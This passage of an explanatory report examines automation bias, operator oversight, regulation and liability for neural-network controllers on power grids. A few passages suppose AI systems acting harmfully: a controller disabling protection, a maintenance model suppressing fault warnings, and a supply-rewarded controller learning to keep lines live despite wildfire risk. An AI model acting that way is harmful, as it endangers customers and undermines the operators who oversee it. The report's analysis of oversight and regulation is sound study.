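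Psychologists call the resulting tendency automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Published error rates for grid operators working with machine-learning assistants are scarce, so the closest evidence comes from other monitoring tasks. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students track a target and watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

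If grid operators accepted wrong recommendations at that rate, they would approve about 68 of the 105 each year. The real figure could be much lower, because the students were new to the task and had little at stake, while control-room operators train for years. It could also be higher, since a flawed dispatch is harder to recognise than a gauge in the wrong position. In a follow-up study in 2000, the same researchers found that people made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

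Operators find it harder to check a recommendation carefully during a disturbance, when they also have to deal with alarms. But this workload is also a reason to want the software. In 2022, CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in network operation. The group's technical brochure lists data overload and operators' growing cognitive load among the problems these tools could help with. A tool that reduces 1,000 alarms to one likely cause could give the operator time to think, but it also makes the operator more dependent on the tool being right.

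### Losing the skill to disagree

An operator needs practice to recognise a bad recommendation. Suppose an operator used to make 20 voltage corrections by hand each shift, and a neural controller now handles 99% of them. The operator now makes an average of one correction every five shifts, probably an unusual one that the controller could not handle. Stewart and colleagues warn that people may lose the skills and awareness of context that these tasks require, which becomes a problem if the software is unavailable or makes decisions that nobody recognises as risky.

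NERC has presented the same change as a benefit. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, cites a shortage of skilled workers and suggests that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. A junior operator with a good assistant may perform better this year than one without it, but learn less from the work. In ten years, the utility could have few senior operators left who can tell when the assistant is wrong.

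Simulator training and regular shifts without the tool's recommendations can replace some of the practice operators lose. Running one shift in twenty this way would give up about 5% of the tool's benefit, if its benefit on those shifts would have been average.

A utility could also measure how well approval works by inserting, say, 50 deliberately wrong recommendations over a year, with a block that prevents the software from carrying them out. If operators approve 10 of them, they miss roughly a fifth of errors of that kind. The test recommendations would have to resemble the controller's real mistakes, which is difficult for mistakes that nobody has seen yet. Operators also need evidence independent of the controller, such as a separate power-flow calculation of what the action would do. Otherwise a false reading that causes a bad recommendation will also make that recommendation look sensible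 to the operator.

### Tying autonomy to the consequence of failure

If operators cannot check everything carefully, a utility has to choose what they check most closely. Stewart and colleagues propose basing that choice on the consequences of failure. Autonomous protection, which may need the fallback described earlier, is at the high end of their scale. Customer energy reports are at the low end, where more automation is tolerable because mistakes are annoying but harmless.

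The scheme classifies systems by what their outputs can do, regardless of how advanced the model is. A large language model that drafts a customer's report could run unattended, but a network with a few hundred weights could not if it can block a relay. The hypothetical controller that disables protection on a grid with many small generators belongs near the top of the scale. The maintenance model that suppresses fault warnings is harder to place because it doesn't control any equipment, yet a transformer could fail if the missing warnings meant that nobody inspected it.

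Consequences also depend on scale and on the state of the grid. Delaying one car's charging affects only its owner, but delaying a whole fleet's affects the grid. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the operational risks. A utility that classified each charger separately would put the whole fleet in the lowest category. A sensible classification would use the largest change that one software fault could cause when the grid has the least margin.

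In some high-consequence decisions, every option does harm. In dry, windy weather, Californian utilities sometimes cut off customers to keep their lines from starting wildfires. Stewart and colleagues argue that temporary loss of power is preferable to irreversible harm, and that engineers should build this priority into a model's objectives and risk thresholds. A controller rewarded only for keeping customers supplied would learn to leave the lines on. Suppose shutting off a district would lose 240,000 customer-hours of supply, and leaving it on carries a 1% chance of a fire. The controller will choose the shutoff only if its designers set the penalty for a fire at least as high as the penalty for losing 24 million customer-hours. Someone has to set that penalty before the controller is trained, and an operator who approves individual actions later may never see it.

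### Binding rules in North America

NERC writes reliability standards for the North American transmission grid, and in the United States they become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In early 2024, according to NERC, more than 1,800 registered organizations had to keep evidence that they complied with more than 100 standards.

Most of these standards regulate functions rather than particular technologies, so they still apply when a utility hands a function to a neural network. The utility must still staff its real-time positions with certified operators, for example, and ensure that a person or an automated system assesses the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. If a neural controller pushes a line past its limit, the utility has the same duty to correct the overload as if an employee had caused it.

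The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cyber standards cover the computers on which such a controller would run. They deal with access, software changes, suppliers and the reporting of attacks, with stricter requirements for systems that could do more damage. In a major control centre, a retrained network would probably count as a software change. But the required testing is meant to show that security controls still work, so the retrained network could pass while making worse decisions than the old one.

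FERC recently approved 11 revised CIP standards that let companies use virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several separate virtual computers, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. It also approved CIP-003-11, which adds password protection for remote users and intrusion detection at low-impact sites. These protections matter for learned control because low-impact sites can supply a controller's measurements. None of the updates sets a test for the controller's decisions. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that there was no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector, and they expected standards to lag behind adoption.

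The most prominent new rules about AI and the grid treat AI as a user of electricity. On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads", which include AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines, by the end of the year. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that the order also opens the way to registering the data centres themselves, which would make them directly accountable to regulators. The proposed standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, and still need approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The standards address sudden disconnections like the one in Virginia, but do not regulate neural networks that control a grid.

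NERC has acknowledged that it writes standards slowly. Its board created a task force to speed up the process because risks to the grid were emerging faster than NERC could write standards for them (NERC, 2025).

### What falls to state regulators

NERC's authority excludes local distribution networks, where home batteries and car chargers connect. Much of the research on learned voltage control concerns these networks. In the United States, their oversight falls mainly to state commissions, some of which are only now finding out what their utilities use.

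On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. The first reports are due within 60 days, or by mid-November, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Utilities must report what each system does and what type of AI it uses, and the commission will use the answers to decide what further rules it needs. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called possible failure or misconfiguration "a new risk category" for the commission. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the order covers gas and water as well as electricity. Because utilities describe their own systems, the result is closer to an inventory than the audit mentioned in that headline. If a fault appears in one supplier's model, the commission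 could use the inventory to find which other utilities run it.

In Connecticut, Attorney General William Tong and the consumer counsel have asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar inquiry. Their petition cites statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI, according to Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want details of each system, the level of human oversight and any outside vendors. Tong said there is no question that the state's utilities are using AI.

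### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the supply of electricity. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document it, keep logs, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. The utility that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The supplier must design the system so that these people can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and can override or stop the system.

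These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to install controllers early. It is unclear whether retraining counts as such a change. A utility could argue that new weights in the same network are not a new design, even if they change what the controller does.

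It is also unclear which grid controllers count as safety components. A neural network that decides which customers to disconnect in an emergency very likely does, because its purpose is to protect the grid and its failure could endanger people. A demand forecast probably doesn't. Dispatch is somewhere in between, because its purpose is to save money but a bad dispatch can use up the margin that keeps the grid secure, as in the example of the three lines.

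The Act requires suppliers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Most blackouts end within a day, so a supplier might argue that they are not irreversible and that the shorter deadline doesn't apply. Reports that cover only serious harm will also omit near misses, such as a bad recommendation that an operator caught. Other utilities would learn more about a shared fault, and sooner, from reports of near misses.

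Member states must also provide regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to others. A sandbox for a grid controller could start with shadow running, in which the controller's outputs are recorded but not used, and then let it control a few devices within strict limits. The regulator would see failures that the supplier might not publish.

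### Guidance that nobody has to follow

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the technology, consider whether a particular use justifies the risk, set up governance, and build in oversight and failsafes. The principles are not binding, but a court or regulator might later use them to judge whether a utility had been careful. The British energy regulator, Ofgem, also issued AI guidance in 2025, which adds no new obligations. China's planning and energy agencies issued a policy in September 2025 that mainly promotes the use of AI in power grids and other parts of the energy sector.

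### Who answers for a bad action

Suppose a supplier's neural controller recommends a dispatch, an operator approves it, and the result is an outage that costs the utility €10 million.

The operator is the easiest person to blame, because the log records their name and approval. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", in which a human takes the blame for a system they had little control over. If the operator had 30 seconds, no independent calculation and 143 other recommendations to check that shift, disciplining them would do little to prevent another outage. The 2000 study found that accountability can make people more careful, but this only works if they have the time and information to act on it.

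Regulators will usually hold the utility responsible. NERC's standards bind the registered company, and FERC can approve penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day. Buying the software from another company does not release the utility from its duties. However, its liability to customers for an outage may be small, because supply terms often exclude compensation unless the utility was grossly negligent.

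The supplier's responsibility depends largely on the contract. If the contract caps damages at one year's fee of €200,000, the utility bears €9.8 million of a €10 million loss, and the supplier has little financial reason to spend more on safety. A small utility may be unable to negotiate a higher cap. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states have to apply it from 9 December 2026. It could help people injured by a defective controller or households whose property the controller damaged, but it does not cover a utility's commercial losses. Under the AI Act, a utility can take on the supplier's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and extensive retraining on its own data might count as a substantial modification.

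All of these claims require evidence of what went wrong, and the supplier may hold most of the evidence about its own fault. A utility can address this by requiring access to the logs and stored versions in the purchase contract. Stewart and colleagues say that AI creates new boundaries of shared risk among utilities, vendors, developers and regulators. When risk is shared, each party can easily assume that another is managing it.

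Regulators rarely suffer the consequences of a bad decision, but they can share responsibility for one if they approved a system without understanding it. They may also come to rely on software. NERC has suggested that AI could assess routine compliance while staff review the cases it flags. These staff could make the same errors of omission as the students, since nobody would look at a breach that the software missed.

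### Stricter rules and the cost of delay

The case for stricter rules is strongest for closed-loop control of transmission equipment. A utility that installs a flawed controller gets all of the savings, but customers and neighbouring grids bear most of the cost of a blackout. Market pressure alone will not correct that. Competing suppliers also have little reason to tell one another about failures. Stewart and colleagues warn that early adopters will bear the burden of poor implementations and immature models. Mandatory reporting would at least let other utilities learn from those problems.

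However, slow approval has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. NERC argues that the grid is becoming more complex and that AI could help with forecasting, voltage control, restoring power after an outage and detecting intruders. This view is preliminary, and NERC says it compiled its list of uses from public material, some of it generated by AI. Still, the Iberian blackout, in which operators had no time to switch reactors by hand, supports the general argument.

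A rough calculation can compare the outages a review prevents with those its delay allows. Suppose a new controller would prevent one large outage every ten years. Delaying it by two years for a review would then allow 0.2 more outages on average. If the review removes a flaw that had a 2% chance of causing an outage each year, it prevents 0.2 outages over ten years of service, which offsets the delay. A review could easily prevent more harm than that for a controller that can black out a region, but probably not for a forecast that an optimiser and an operator both check.

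Nobody knows these probabilities for a real controller, and the two sides of the debate disagree mainly about them. Staged permission reduces the need to guess, because a controller can start by only making recommendations and gain authority as its record grows. But a good record in ordinary conditions is little evidence of how it will perform in emergencies. Rules that apply only to transmission could also shift learned control to local networks, where oversight is weaker.
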